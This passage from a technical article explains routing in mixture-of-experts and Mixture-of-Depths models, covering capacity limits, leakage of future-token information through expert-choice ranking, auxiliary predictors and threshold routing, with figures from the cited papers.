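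Riquelme and colleagues trained with a capacity factor of 1.05 and then tried smaller ones. For one of their largest models, a factor of 0.5 with score order cut the number of operations from 136% of an ordinary model's to 100%. Precision on the training collection's classes fell from 60.6% to 59.4%, still above the ordinary model's 56.7%. Running time fell much less, from 165% of the ordinary model's to 156%, partly because moving tokens between devices also takes time.

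In a small model, lowering the capacity factor much further during fine-tuning, to 0.1, reduced accuracy from 77.4% to 68.6%. Using score order in both training stages raised it only to 71.8%. With score order, accuracy was higher when capacity was low only in pre-training (74.1%) than when it was low only in fine-tuning (71.7%).

### Computing without a limit

*MegaBlocks* (Gale, Narayanan and colleagues, 2022) removed the need for equal buffers. It treats the work of all the experts as one large matrix with a separate block for each expert, and lets the blocks differ in height. It builds each block from fixed-size tiles, typically 128 by 128, and computes only the tiles it needs. An expert with 300 tokens needs three rows of tiles, the last one partly empty, and an expert with 1,000 needs eight. No token overflows, and the program doesn't have to pad every expert to the size of the busiest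 one.

An earlier system, Tutel, avoided dropping tokens by raising the capacity factor whenever necessary, which meant padding every expert's batch to the size of the busiest expert's. According to Gale and colleagues, some models needed a factor of 11, and in others the required factor jumped unpredictably during training. MegaBlocks trained up to 40% faster than Tutel.

With ordinary token choice, either method removes the dependence that comes from full buffers. Each token's own scores determine its experts, and those experts always process it. The time a layer takes can still depend on the rest of the batch, since a popular expert has more tokens to process. Dropless computation doesn't remove the dependence on other tokens in expert choice, because the router selects tokens by ranking them against each other.

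The effect of capacity limits on quality varies between experiments. Gale and colleagues trained language models with 64 experts on 10 billion tokens. The experts lowered validation loss by 0.15 with a capacity factor of 1, and by 0.26 without dropped tokens. Fedus and colleagues found a much smaller effect in a model that sends each token to one expert. Cutting the capacity factor from 2 to 1 increased the loss by only 0.007 and raised speed from 860 to 1,000 examples per second.

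The gap most likely arose because the routers differed in how evenly they spread tokens. Fedus and colleagues used a training penalty that kept the loads even, and they typically dropped fewer than 1% of tokens. Gale and colleagues stress that routing can remain very uneven despite such penalties. The two experiments also used different training tasks, and Fedus and colleagues compared two capacity limits rather than a limit with no limit.

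### Do current systems still drop tokens?

Some systems drop tokens that exceed an expert's capacity limit, but dropping is no longer necessary. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes a widely used training library that drops no tokens by default. Users can still choose a mode with a capacity limit, which drops the excess tokens and can pad every expert's input to the same size.

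The developers of the language model Mellum2 chose dropless training too. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) found no meaningful difference in quality among capacity factors from 1.0 to 1.5 in short runs, so a measured gain wasn't the main reason for removing the limit. Early in training, when the router spread tokens unevenly, each dropless step took about 15% longer than a step with a factor of 1.5. The difference shrank as the loads evened out.

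*Slicing and Dicing* (2026) points out that a capacity factor of 2, a common and generous limit, leaves at least half the capacity unused and still can't rule out overflow. CIPHER-MoE, however, continues to drop tokens at the largest scale, for efficiency and because dropping did better than rerouting in its tests.

These reports are about training, and a company can serve the same weights with a different capacity limit or none. They therefore can't be used to determine whether one user's request can take buffer places from another's. That depends on how the serving program groups requests, how large its buffers are, and what it does when they fill up. It matters because an attacker could fill the buffers on purpose.

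## How much can routing tell an early token about later ones?

If a later token can change how the program routes an earlier one, the earlier token's routing carries some information about the later token. Two papers have calculated how much. One estimate is about 50 bits per token for a modest model, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. The other is an amount that shrinks towards zero as the selection pool grows. Both are estimates of what routing could carry. The best evidence that a model uses this information is an experiment in which the training loss fell by about 10% when the pool was small.

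### From a later score to an earlier prediction

Suppose an expert has one place, and two neighbouring tokens compete for it. The first is "very", which scores 0.5. If the second is "good", which scores 0.9, it takes the place and "very" skips the expert. If the second is "bad", which scores 0.1, the expert processes "very".

The model then predicts the next word from the vector at "very", which contains the expert's output only in texts where "bad" comes next. Training adjusts the expert to reduce the prediction error, so its output can learn to make "bad" more likely. Later layers can learn to favour "good" when that output is missing. The model gets both predictions right without learning anything about when people write one or the other.

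An expert's decision to take or skip a token carries one bit, enough to tell two words apart. The models that Wang and colleagues trained have a vocabulary of 32,064 tokens, so identifying one takes 15 bits, which have 32,768 possible combinations. A single layer with 16 experts makes 16 such decisions about every token, and a model has many layers.

The later token's score can easily depend on which word it is, since its vector starts out as a representation of that word. The earlier token must also be close to the cutoff, which is a harder condition to meet. When one token in a pool is swapped for another and the remaining scores stay the same, each expert gains or loses at most one of the remaining tokens. That token is always the neighbour in a pool of two but could be any of 511 in a pool of 512, so in the larger pool a word is much less likely to affect the routing of the token just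 before it.

### Counting the possible assignments

Wang and colleagues count how many different assignments an expert-choice layer can produce. Suppose the pool has N tokens, the layer has E experts, and each token gets K experts on average (K is the c of earlier formulas). Each expert then takes a fraction R = K/E of the tokens, which is k = R · N tokens.

One expert can fill its places in "N choose k" ways, the number of different groups of k tokens in a pool of N. The experts fill their places independently, so the layer has (N choose k)^E possible assignments. The base-2 logarithm converts this into bits, and dividing by N gives the bits per token:

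I = E · log2(N choose k) / N

A simpler formula comes from writing N choose k as a product of k fractions:

N/k · (N − 1)/(k − 1) · … · (N − k + 1)/1

Every fraction is at least N/k, which is larger than (N − k)/k, and that equals (1 − R)/R. The whole product is therefore larger than (1 − R)/R multiplied by itself k times. Since E · k/N = K, this gives

I > K · log2((1 − R)/R)

With 2 of 16 experts per token, R is 1/8 and (1 − R)/R is 7. The base-2 logarithm of 7 is about 2.81, so each layer can carry more than 5.6 bits per token, and nine layers can carry more than 50. Wang and colleagues conclude that this is enough for each token's routing to reveal the next token. If identifying a token takes 15 bits, 50 bits would be enough to identify the next three.

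The 50 bits are a low estimate of the number of assignments. Without the simplification, the first formula gives about 78 bits per token for the same nine layers in a long pool. Using more and smaller experts raises the number. The paper's own one-billion-parameter design has 64 experts, six per token and nine layers. If it used expert choice, the simplified formula would give 177 bits. Mixture-of-Depths can carry much less information, because it makes only one decision per token in each routed block. When a block processes an eighth of the tokens, that decision carries at most 0.54 bits on average, so it would take 28 routed blocks to reach 15 bits.

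None of these figures measures how much information about later tokens a trained model uses. The count includes every assignment the rule allows, but much of a token's routing follows from its own vector, which the model already has.

*Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2026) makes a similar count for gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model that uses token choice and sends each token to four of 32 experts in each of its 24 layers. The total is about 363 bits per token, which the paper calls an "extremely loose" upper limit because choices in different layers are correlated and depend on the context. But given the text so far, the router's output is fixed apart from rounding error, so the routing would contain no information about later tokens even if all 363 bits were in use.

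Leakage depends on how uncertain a token's routing remains once the token and everything before it are known. If a predictor that sees only the current token gets 95% of an expert's decisions right, each decision can carry at most 0.29 bits on average about anything else, including later text.

### What the cutoff gives away

Sun and colleagues separate the part of the routing that comes from later tokens. A program that had to reproduce the selection one token at a time, using only the scores so far, would sometimes fail, because the real selection also depended on later scores. Someone who had seen the whole sequence could prevent these failures by giving the program a message in advance. Sun and colleagues define the leakage as the length in bits of the shortest message that always lets the program succeed.

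In expert-choice routing, a token's own score and the cutoff determine whether the expert processes it. In the first section's example, the third token scores 0.5, and whether it goes through the block depends on the fourth token's score. A program that already knows the cutoff is 0.55 can make the third token skip the block without waiting for that score. The same holds for every other token in the pool, so storing the cutoff in b bits limits the leakage to b bits per expert and pool, regardless of the pool's size. Common number formats use 16 or 32 bits.

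With 16-bit scores and a large pool, several tokens may tie at the cutoff score, with places for only some of them. If the program fills those places in order of position, the message also has to include how many tied tokens to accept. That takes up to 13 more bits for a pool of 8,192, which would nearly double the limit.

The limits for different experts and layers add up. Given the cutoffs in the first routed layer, each token's routing there depends only on its own score. The vectors that reach the second routed layer depend only on earlier text and those cutoffs, so the same reasoning applies to that layer and each one after it. For the model with 16 experts and nine layers, 16-bit cutoffs give a limit of 16 × 9 × 16 = 2,304 bits for the whole pool. The table divides this limit among the tokens and leaves out ties. The figures are calculated from the two bounds, not measured.

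| Tokens in the pool | Possible assignments, bits per token | Limit from 16-bit cutoffs, bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | more than 50 | 4.5 |
| 2,048 | more than 50 | 1.1 |
| 8,192 | more than 50 | 0.28 |
| 524,288 | more than 50 | 0.004 |

With 32-bit cutoffs, the values in the last column double. For Mixture-of-Depths, a 16-bit cutoff over a sequence of 2,048 tokens can convey less than 0.01 bits of information per token in each routed block.

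These are averages, so they don't rule out a large leak at a few positions. In a pool of 8,192, 2,304 bits would still be enough to identify the next token at about 150 places. But the size of the cutoffs does limit the total benefit. Prediction loss, measured in bits, is the length of the text after compression with the model's predictions. Someone could send the 2,304 bits of cutoffs followed by the compressed text, and the receiver could decode it by running the model. If the cutoffs shortened the compressed text by more than 2,304 bits on average, the whole message would beat the best compression possible. So over the whole pool, leakage can't push the loss more than 2,304 bits below that of an ideal predictor that sees only earlier text.

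### What if the cutoff had unlimited precision?

The two bounds are compatible because they assume different precision for the cutoff. Sun and colleagues show that a single cutoff with unlimited precision could carry as much information as the count of assignments implies.

In their construction, the cutoff lies between 0 and 1, and each token's score is the midpoint of the range where the cutoff could still be. The first token scores 0.5. If the expert selects it, the cutoff must be in the lower half, so the second token scores 0.25; otherwise the cutoff is in the upper half, and the second token scores 0.75. Each decision halves the range and reveals one more binary digit of the cutoff. Earlier scores and decisions help as little as possible in predicting the next decision, because each new score falls in the middle of the remaining range.

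With four tokens and two places, the construction includes these two sequences of scores:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence A | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.1875 | 1 and 2 |
| Sequence B | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.4375 | 1 and 4 |

The first two scores are the same in both sequences, but the expert selects token 2 only in sequence A. The sequences are identical up to and including token 2, so the selection decision must carry the information that distinguishes them.

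The general proof uses the same idea. If there were fewer messages than possible selections, two different selections would have to share a message. At the first token where the selections differ, the scores so far are identical, because in this construction they depend only on earlier decisions. With the same scores and the same message, the program makes the same decision in both cases and gets one of them wrong. It therefore needs at least log2(N choose k) bits per expert, and summing over all experts again gives the count of Wang and colleagues.

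Sun and colleagues mistakenly describe this quantity as O(N log N), meaning that it grows faster than the number of tokens. A pool of N tokens has 2^N subsets, so one expert's selection can never carry more than N bits. Choosing 64 tokens out of 512 takes about 274 bits, whereas N · log2 N would be 4,608, or nine bits for each yes-or-no decision. The amount grows in proportion to N, which is why Wang and colleagues' per-token figure is the same for any pool size. An illustration in Sun and colleagues' appendix gives the correct figure of N bits. The error doesn't affect their finite-precision limit.

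No real router could follow the construction for long, because the gap between neighbouring scores halves with every token and a 16-bit cutoff runs out of digits after at most 16 tokens. The lower limit is therefore the relevant one for real models, since the hardware can't provide the 50 bits through the ranking.

Finite precision doesn't make the ranking causal, because a 16-bit cutoff calculated from the current sequence depends on later tokens. Sun and colleagues write that their method, which fixes the cutoffs beforehand, is still causal because it stores them with finite precision. The better reason is that those cutoffs come from earlier batches.

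### Do models use the information?

Wang and colleagues tested this by changing the size of the pool. They trained a model with two billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, using expert choice within chunks of 512, 2,048 or 8,192 tokens. A whole training sequence, which they call a "sentence", is 2,048 tokens long, so the smallest chunk is a quarter of a sequence and the largest covers four.

The loss was about 10% lower with chunks of 512 tokens than with the larger chunks. Sun and colleagues found the opposite with pools of about 2,000 tokens or more, where the smallest pool gave the highest training loss.

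A second run used the same chunk size but shuffled the tokens of the batch before dividing them up, so each token competed mostly with tokens from other texts. Each pool had as many tokens and places as before, so the advantage should have remained if small pools helped for some other reason, but it disappeared. (Shuffling "mitigated" the drop according to the paper's text, and eliminated it according to a figure caption.) The advantage must have come from competing with nearby tokens of the same text.

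Shuffling separates a token from the nearby tokens before it as well as those after it, so the experiment doesn't completely isolate leakage from later tokens. The model might instead have gained from comparing each token with earlier text, which would be legitimate. Leakage is the more likely explanation, because the chunks of 2,048 tokens also contained that earlier text and produced no such drop. The experiment also compares chunk sizes only with each other, so if the larger chunks leaked a little too, the comparison would understate the total leakage.

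Wang and colleagues report validation perplexities between about 7.9 and 9.6 for their other models of one and three billion parameters, which correspond to a loss of 3.0 to 3.3 bits per token. If the two-billion-parameter model was similar, its 10% drop in loss is roughly 0.3 bits per token, or about 160 bits per chunk of 512 tokens. The per-token figure is far less than the 15 bits needed to name any token in the vocabulary, and well below the limit of 4.5 bits for the example with 16 experts and nine layers. The model could have read off the next word at about one position in ten, or had a slight hint at most positions, but it was not reading off the next word everywhere.

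The same estimate suggests that something other than number formats prevented leakage in the larger chunks. At 2,048 tokens, the limit for that example is 1.1 bits per token, more than three times what the model seems to have gained at 512, yet the drop did not appear. A more plausible reason is that a token's routing in a larger pool depends on so many other tokens that it carries little information about any particular one, including the next.

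Wang and colleagues call leakage "fatal" because it harms generalisation and makes evaluation unreliable. *The Mask Is Not the Model* (2026), a paper on checking whether models are causal, points out that leakage lowers both training loss and validation perplexity, so it looks like an improvement. Validation usually processes complete texts in a single pass, as training does, so the later tokens are still available. The gain disappears only when the model generates text itself.

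This has already misled researchers working on a different kind of model. *SR-TTT Does Not Learn Retrieval* (2026) corrects an earlier claim about a model that updates some of its weights as it reads and keeps surprising tokens in a cache. The cache let every position attend to later tokens. The program also calculated the threshold for "surprising" from the whole sequence, which the correction calls "a second future channel". Changing the last eight tokens of the input altered the model's output at the first position. The apparent learned retrieval came largely from the model using the answer, which was already in its input. The correction does not measure the threshold's effect separately, so the case is weak evidence of how much a cutoff leaks.

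### Does it matter that the ranking is not differentiable?

In a footnote, Wen and colleagues write that SeqTopK, their ranking of token–expert pairs across a sequence, doesn't leak "differentiable information" about future tokens. The ranking is not differentiable because a tiny change in a later token's score usually doesn't change the order, so the gradient doesn't capture the later token's effect on the earlier one.

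This is true, but it rules out only one way of learning to use the information. In the example with "very", no training signal passes from the prediction at "very" back to the score of "good" or "bad". Training therefore can't directly adjust those scores to make them a better signal, but it doesn't need to, because the two words already have different scores. The expert's weights receive an ordinary training signal whenever the expert runs, so training can fit them to the fact that its runs on "very" coincide with "bad", just as models learn from the words of a text even though words aren't differentiable.

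The router gets a training signal through the score that multiplies the expert's output, so training raises the score of "very" if running the expert there reduces the error. Once the score is high enough that "very" also wins the place from "good", the expert's output makes the predictions in those cases worse, and training lowers the score again. This could keep "very" near the cutoff, where its routing carries information about the next word. Nobody seems to have tested whether this happens.

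The chunk-size experiment is the strongest evidence against relying on the footnote. The model still appears to have exploited information from later tokens when chunks were small, even though expert choice uses the same kind of non-differentiable ranking as SeqTopK.

A related older experiment can't settle how much information about later tokens routing can give an early one. In *Efficient Language Modeling with Sparse all-MLP*, Yu, Artetxe and colleagues (2022) built a language model without attention. Its router assigned each feature, one entry of the vectors at all positions, to an expert using that feature's values across the whole text. This version had the lowest perplexity of those they compared, which they attributed to leakage. They replaced it with two others, one with fixed assignments and one whose router used only the first 20% of the tokens while the model predicted the rest.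 But in the leaking version, the numbers that multiplied the experts' outputs also depended on later tokens. These multipliers are differentiable, so information could get through them without the ranking. In expert choice, the multiplier is the token's own score, and only the selection depends on later tokens.

It is still unclear whether SeqTopK leaks enough to matter. It can leak less than expert choice because it uses one cutoff per layer instead of one per expert. For OLMoE's 16 layers, 16-bit cutoffs allow 256 bits per sequence, or 0.06 bits per token over 4,096 tokens, again ignoring ties. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned for at most 200 steps, which gave the model little time to learn to pass information this way. Their fine-tuned models also beat ordinary token choice on maths and programming problems that required generating the answer, so leakage can't explain those gains.

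Their pretraining runs, which used about 30 billion tokens, are harder to judge. The sequence lengths included 1,024 tokens, which is between the chunk size where Wang and colleagues saw the drop and the next larger size, where they did not. The later tests were mostly multiple-choice, and a program that scores a complete answer in one pass can let later tokens affect the routing of earlier ones.

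A more direct test is to replace everything after a given position with unrelated text and measure how well the model still predicts the original next token. If its predictions get worse on average, the model was using the later tokens.

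## How do auxiliary predictors make step-by-step generation possible?

During generation, the program can't rank the newest token against later ones, but it can estimate whether that token would have been selected. Training sequences are complete, so their rankings show which tokens were selected, and a small classifier can learn to predict this from a single token's vector. Raposo and colleagues tested two ways of doing this for Mixture-of-Depths. They either trained the router so that its score alone shows whether a token would be selected, or left the router as it was and added a separate network, called an auxiliary predictor or auxiliary router.

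### A loss on the router itself

A router score can be any number, and the cutoff differs from one sequence to the next, so a score of 0.5 by itself doesn't settle whether a token goes through the block. The auxiliary loss moves the cutoff to a known place. The program first turns the score r(i) into a probability with a sigmoid:

p(i) = 1 / (1 + e^(−r(i)))

A score of zero gives a probability of 0.5. The program then ranks the sequence as usual and gives each token a target t(i), which is 1 if the token is among the top scorers and 0 if it isn't. The added loss is the binary cross-entropy between the two, averaged over the tokens:

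L = −[t(i) · log p(i) + (1 − t(i)) · log(1 − p(i))]

For a selected token, only the first term applies, and it is small when p(i) is close to 1. For a skipped token, only the second term applies, and it is small when p(i) is close to 0.

Suppose four tokens with scores of 0.3, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 compete for two places. Their probabilities are 0.57, 0.69, 0.62 and 0.52. The ranking selects the second and third, but all four probabilities are above 0.5. The gradient of this loss with respect to a score is proportional to p(i) − t(i), so training pushes the first and fourth scores down, with strengths of 0.57 and 0.52, and the second and third up, with strengths of 0.31 and 0.38. Over many sequences, the scores of selected tokens become positive and those of the others become negative.

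Generation then needs no ranking. The program sends a token through the block if its probability is above 0.5 and around it otherwise.

The drawback is that one router now serves two purposes. Raposo and colleagues found that the extra loss affected the main language-modelling objective by about 0.2–0.3%. Their best models improved on ordinary transformers by at most 1.5%, so this effect could cancel a seventh to a fifth of the gain.

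Mistakes near the boundary may do less harm than others. In the Mixture-of-Depths formula, the raw score also multiplies the block's output, so a token with a score near zero gets almost no update even if it goes through the block. A wrong decision about such a token hardly changes its own vector, but it still affects whether later tokens can attend to it in that block.

### A separate network behind a stop-gradient

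The alternative is a small network that receives the same vector as the router and outputs the probability that the token will be among the top scorers. It trains on the same targets with the same loss.

A stop-gradient separates the predictor from the rest of the model. The vector passes into the predictor unchanged, but no training signal passes back, so the predictor's errors adjust only its own weights. The main model therefore learns exactly what it would have learned without a predictor. If the stop-gradient were removed, training would also alter the model's vectors to make the prediction easier. Raposo and colleagues report that the predictor had no effect on the main objective and no significant effect on the speed of a training step.

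### How good is 99% accuracy?

Raposo and colleagues call the prediction task relatively easy and report that accuracy quickly reaches 99%, though a figure caption in the same paper gives "upwards of 97%" soon into training. The difference matters because few tokens are selected. In the best configuration, 12.5% of tokens go through a routed block, so always predicting "skip" would be right 87.5% of the time.

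A predictor with 99% accuracy makes the wrong decision for about 20 of the 2,048 tokens in a sequence at each routed block. If the block still processes 256 tokens, half of these mistakes are tokens that should have gone through, so the block misses about 10 of the 256 tokens it should process, or 4%. At 97% accuracy, it misses about 31, or 12%.

Mistakes also accumulate across blocks. If a predictor matches the ranking's decision for 99% of tokens in each of 12 routed blocks, and mistakes in different blocks are independent, about 89% of tokens (0.99^12) get the same decision as under the ranking in every block. At 97% accuracy, about 69% do. Mistakes are unlikely to be independent, however. A token near the cutoff in one block may be near it in the next, which would concentrate the mistakes on fewer tokens. But a wrong decision also changes the vectors that later routers and predictors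 receive, which can cause more mistakes. Even a token routed correctly in every block can attend to tokens that were routed incorrectly.

A more informative test is therefore to measure how well the model predicts text when the predictor makes the selections. Raposo and colleagues did this on 256,000 held-out sequences, about 500 million tokens, and found little loss in quality when they switched from ranking to prediction. They plot the result but don't give a number for the loss. Some of their models still did better than the best ordinary transformer while using less computation per pass. This is good evidence that prediction works for their models, at least on existing text, but weaker evidence about long generated texts, where an early mistake can change the text the model has to continue.

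### What can't a predictor learn?

No predictor can recover the part of a selection that depends only on later tokens. In the four-token example, the third token goes through the block if the fourth scores below 0.5. Suppose that happens in 70% of the texts that begin with these three tokens. The predictor receives the same vector in all of them, so it always gives the same output. Cross-entropy is lowest when that output is 0.7, and the program then always sends the token through. That choice is wrong in 30% of cases, and no rule can do better with the same information, so a larger predictor or longer training would not help.

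In general, if q is the probability that the ranking selects a token given the text so far, the best possible accuracy for that token is the larger of q and 1 − q. Accuracy can be high on average because most tokens score well above or well below the cutoff, whatever comes later. The predictor can approximate the router's score from the same vector and learn roughly where the cutoff usually lies, so its mistakes should fall mainly on tokens close to it. (A constant cutoff applied to the score itself would do a similar job.)

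High accuracy also limits leakage. At 99%, the limit is 0.08 bits per decision on average, compared with 0.29 bits at 95%.

This limit is reliable only for the first routed block, because that block's output vectors may already contain information about later text. A predictor in a later block can use this information during training but not during generation, so its training accuracy may overstate how well it will do. The test on held-out sequences avoids this problem, as long as predictors replace the ranking in every routed block.

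### Can routing become too predictable?

The auxiliary loss trains the router, so it can change which tokens the router selects to make the selection easier to predict, whereas training a predictor behind a stop-gradient doesn't affect the router. Bae, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods in *Mixture-of-Recursions* and found that letting the loss change the selection can help or do serious damage.

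Their model applies the same stack of layers to a token up to three times. All tokens go through the first pass, two-thirds through the second, and one-third through the third. Each pass ranks only the tokens that the previous pass selected. A token that stops after one pass can't rejoin, so one wrong decision to stop can make it miss two passes.

The table shows some of the trained versions. "Dead positions" are positions in the sequence that the last pass never selected in a test on 500 texts. The benchmark score is the average accuracy on six sets of questions. Unless otherwise noted, the router is a two-layer network whose output is multiplied by 0.1.

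| Version | Prediction accuracy | Dead positions | Language-model loss | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | – | 0% | 2.934 | 39.1% |
| Separate predictor | 89.2% | 0% | 2.889 | 39.4% |
| Loss on router, weight 0.001 | 99.1% | 0% | 2.882 | 40.0% |
| Loss on router, weight 0.01 | 99.6% | 0% | 2.897 | 39.2% |
| Loss on router, weight 0.1 | 99.8% | 0% | 3.042 | 37.6% |
| Loss on router, weight 0.01, output not scaled down | 100.0% | 65.9% | 2.919 | 35.5% |
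| Loss on router, weight 0.001, linear router | 99.2% | 0.1% | 2.867 | 40.1% |

The separate predictor did much worse here than in Mixture-of-Depths, perhaps partly because the task is harder. When one-third or two-thirds of the tokens continue, always guessing the more common outcome is right about two-thirds of the time, compared with seven-eighths when only one-eighth continue.

Putting the loss on the router raised accuracy to 99.1%, and the model predicted text slightly better than with the separate predictor. Raposo and colleagues had found that this loss made text prediction slightly worse. The two results don't directly conflict, because Bae and colleagues compared the remedies with each other, not with a model that had neither. A difference of 0.3% between two training runs may also be due to chance.

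Raising the weight of the auxiliary loss from 0.001 to 0.1 increased accuracy by only 0.7 points and made the model predict text worse than one that selected tokens at random.

The version with 100% accuracy had a different problem, because it chose almost the same positions in every text. The last pass takes a third of the tokens, so at most about 67% of positions can be dead, and this version reached 65.9%. Such a selection is perfectly predictable because a token's position is known in advance, and it doesn't depend on future tokens. But it ignores the text's content, and the benchmark score fell well below that of random selection. Accuracy alone therefore can't show that a router works.

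Bae and colleagues chose the linear router in the last row. Its scores cluster near 1 for selected tokens and near 0 for the others, which makes decisions during generation clear-cut. This separation also makes the capacity hard to change after training. If an operator wants to process only half as many tokens, scores that are all close to 1 are little help in choosing which ones to leave out.

Token choice would make prediction unnecessary, because each token's own scores determine at the start how many passes it gets. With the same training compute, the token-choice version averaged 40.0% on the benchmarks, compared with 42.6% for the version that ranks tokens and 42.3% for an ordinary transformer with more than twice as many parameters. This suggests that ranking tokens is worthwhile even though it requires a predictor.

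These scores may not show how well the models generate text, because they probably come from ranking complete texts. In one version, the separate predictor was right only 50% of the time, yet the model scored 39.8%, more than the version whose predictor was 89.2% accurate. That would be surprising if the predictor had made the selections during the test.

### Does it help to teach the router which tokens need more work?

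The auxiliary losses described so far train a network to copy the router's ranking. In *Revisiting Auxiliary Losses for Conditional Depth Routing*, Lin (2026) examined losses that train the router itself toward a target ranking.

The experiments trained only the routers, which hold about 0.85 million of the model's 157.5 million parameters. In each routed layer, half of the tokens go through the full feed-forward network and the rest go through one that uses less compute. To measure how much the full network helps with a token, the training program runs both versions and compares the resulting prediction losses. One auxiliary loss trains the router's score to match the difference, and another trains the router to rank tokens correctly.

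Removing both losses improved the model's predictions in all three training runs, for each of two router designs. It also cut training compute from 1.53 to 1.07 times that of a model that always uses the full network. Lin's working hypothesis is that the comparison assumes every later layer will fully process all tokens, when each does so for only half of them, so the router was learning from a situation that never occurs when the model runs. Lin also lists other explanations that the data can't exclude.

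All of these models still rank complete sequences after training, so the study doesn't test predictors for generation. But the same kind of mismatch could affect predictors, because one in an upper block learns from vectors produced when earlier blocks select tokens by ranking. During generation, it receives vectors produced when those blocks select tokens by prediction.

### How many mistakes can a model tolerate?

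The least favourable evidence comes from *MoMa* (Lin, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024), a Meta project on models that read and write text and images as a single sequence of tokens. The models have separate experts for text and images, and each expert selects its highest-scoring tokens from the whole batch. One version adds Mixture-of-Depths to every other layer, and each of these layers has capacity for a quarter of the batch's tokens.

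Lin and colleagues trained the main model first and the auxiliary routers afterwards. Each auxiliary router has two layers. The first halves the length of the token's vector, and the second produces one probability for each expert, or a single probability for a Mixture-of-Depths block. The training targets come from ranking the tokens in the whole batch. During generation, a token goes to each expert or block for which its probability exceeds 0.5, and the original router only supplies the number that multiplies the output. Selection no longer depends on the rest of the batch or on future tokens, because the auxiliary router uses one token's vector at a time.

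Auxiliary routers worked for the expert layers, where the models ranked in the same order as in training, but not for Mixture-of-Depths. The model with both methods had a lower training loss than the model with experts alone, but it did worse when both used auxiliary routers. Its perplexity was 41.4 against 39.0 on web documents that mix text and images, and 215.1 against 194.7 on stock images with captions. In predicting captions for COCO photographs, it did worse than the ordinary model, with a perplexity of 22.9 against 21.7.

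To find the cause, Lin and colleagues went back to ranking whole batches with a smaller Mixture-of-Depths model, which again beat its expert-only counterpart. They then introduced random errors into the selection, and the advantage disappeared once the error rate exceeded 0.5%. They consider a lower error rate impractical for auxiliary routers.

They suggest that routing errors do less harm in expert layers because other experts can still process a token that one expert wrongly leaves out, whereas a Mixture-of-Depths block makes a single decision about each token. A wrong decision in Mixture-of-Depths also changes which tokens later tokens can attend to, which probably makes it more harmful.

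The 0.5% threshold is compatible with the small loss that Raposo and colleagues saw at 97–99% accuracy. It is the error rate at which one model falls behind a particular competitor, so it depends on how large the lead was to begin with and doesn't mark a collapse. The smaller model also had 20 routed layers. If errors were independent, an error rate of 0.5% in each would affect about 10% of tokens in at least one layer, close to the 11% calculated above for 12 blocks at 99% accuracy. Random errors are also likely to be more harmful than a predictor's, because they can hit tokens with very high or very low scores.

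How the auxiliary routers were trained may also explain some of the difference. Raposo and colleagues trained theirs together with the model. Lin and colleagues trained theirs for 5,000 steps in the large Mixture-of-Depths model and 10,000 in the expert-only model they compared it with, and they suggest improving this training in future work. Their result shows that a good training loss doesn't guarantee good generation with a predictor, but it doesn't rule out making Mixture-of-Depths work.

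### The number of processed tokens is no longer fixed

Ranking guarantees that exactly 256 of 2,048 tokens go through a block, but a probability threshold can let through more or fewer, because the program decides about each token separately. The auxiliary loss only makes the total about right on average. In a model that Raposo and colleagues examined, about 12.5% of the router outputs were above 0.5, as intended. If decisions about different tokens were independent, the total for one sequence would typically vary by about 15 tokens either way. The total probably varies more in real texts, since a difficult passage can contain many tokens that the router scores highly.

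This gives up some of the convenience of ranking. When a server generates text for several requests at once, one request's newest token may go through a block while another's skips it, so the amount of work varies between blocks and between steps. The key-value cache also grows unevenly. Lin and colleagues mention both as obstacles to batched generation with Mixture-of-Depths. A program could reserve room for every token in every block, but then it would save less.

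In image generation, the variable total turned out to be an advantage. *DiffMoE* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) deals with diffusion models, which start from random noise and turn it into an image over many steps. All parts of the image are present at every step, so only batch dependence is a problem. During training, each expert selects its tokens from a pool of many images at different stages of noise. That pool is missing when the finished model makes a single image. Ranking the image's tokens only against one another would give each expert the same quota at every step and for every image, unlike in training.

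Their capacity predictor is a two-layer network behind a stop-gradient that estimates, for each token and expert, whether the training pool would have selected that token. The cutoff on its output doesn't have to be 0.5. During training, the program notes the predictor's output for the token that would take an expert's last place, and updates that expert's threshold τ:

τ ← 0.95 · τ + 0.05 · (output for the last place)

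This keeps average computation close to the training level while letting it vary between steps and images. For example, the model used more computation for pictures of technical instruments than for pictures of common animals.

Shi and colleagues measured quality with FID, which scores how much generated images differ statistically from real ones; lower is better. With a fixed quota for each expert, the model scored 15.25 at the full training capacity and 15.99 at 95% of it. With the predictor, it scored 14.41 while using 95% on average. The predictor did better than exact ranking because the ranking available at generation differed from the one used in training. When they varied a single threshold for all experts, image quality got worse if the model processed too many tokens as well as too few.

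## Can the selection rule itself use only past information?

An auxiliary predictor estimates the result of a ranking that the program can't carry out during generation. The alternative is to use a rule that never needs later tokens in both training and generation. With such a rule, either every token gets the same amount of computation or the total may be too high or too low.

### A cutoff carried over from earlier batches

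Expert Threshold routing, the method of Sun and colleagues, compares each router score with a stored cutoff. Expert i processes token t if

r(t,i) > c(i)

where r(t,i) is the token's score for that expert and c(i) is the expert's cutoff. After routing a training batch, the program finds the k-th largest score, which is the lowest score that a ranking would have accepted. It then moves the cutoff slightly towards that score:

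c(i) ← β · c(i) + (1 − β) · (k-th largest score for expert i)

The program routes the batch with the old cutoffs and updates them only afterwards, so no token in the batch affects the selection of another through the cutoffs. Like the model's weights, the cutoffs are adjusted after each batch during training and stay constant during generation.

Sun and colleagues set β to 0.999, so if the cutoff is 0.4 and the k-th largest score is 0.5, the new cutoff is 0.4001. If that score stayed at 0.5, the cutoff would move 63% of the way there in 1,000 steps and 98% in 4,000. The cutoff therefore reflects roughly the last thousand batches, or about 500 million tokens.

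Expert Threshold relaxes one constraint in the optimisation problem behind expert choice. Each expert must take a fraction 1/E of all tokens on average over the training data, rather than exactly k tokens from every batch. With 16 experts, the cutoff should settle near the score that 6.25% of tokens exceed. DiffMoE updates its thresholds with the same kind of running average, but Expert Threshold applies its cutoffs directly to the router scores and needs no predictor.

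### Why training starts with a ranking

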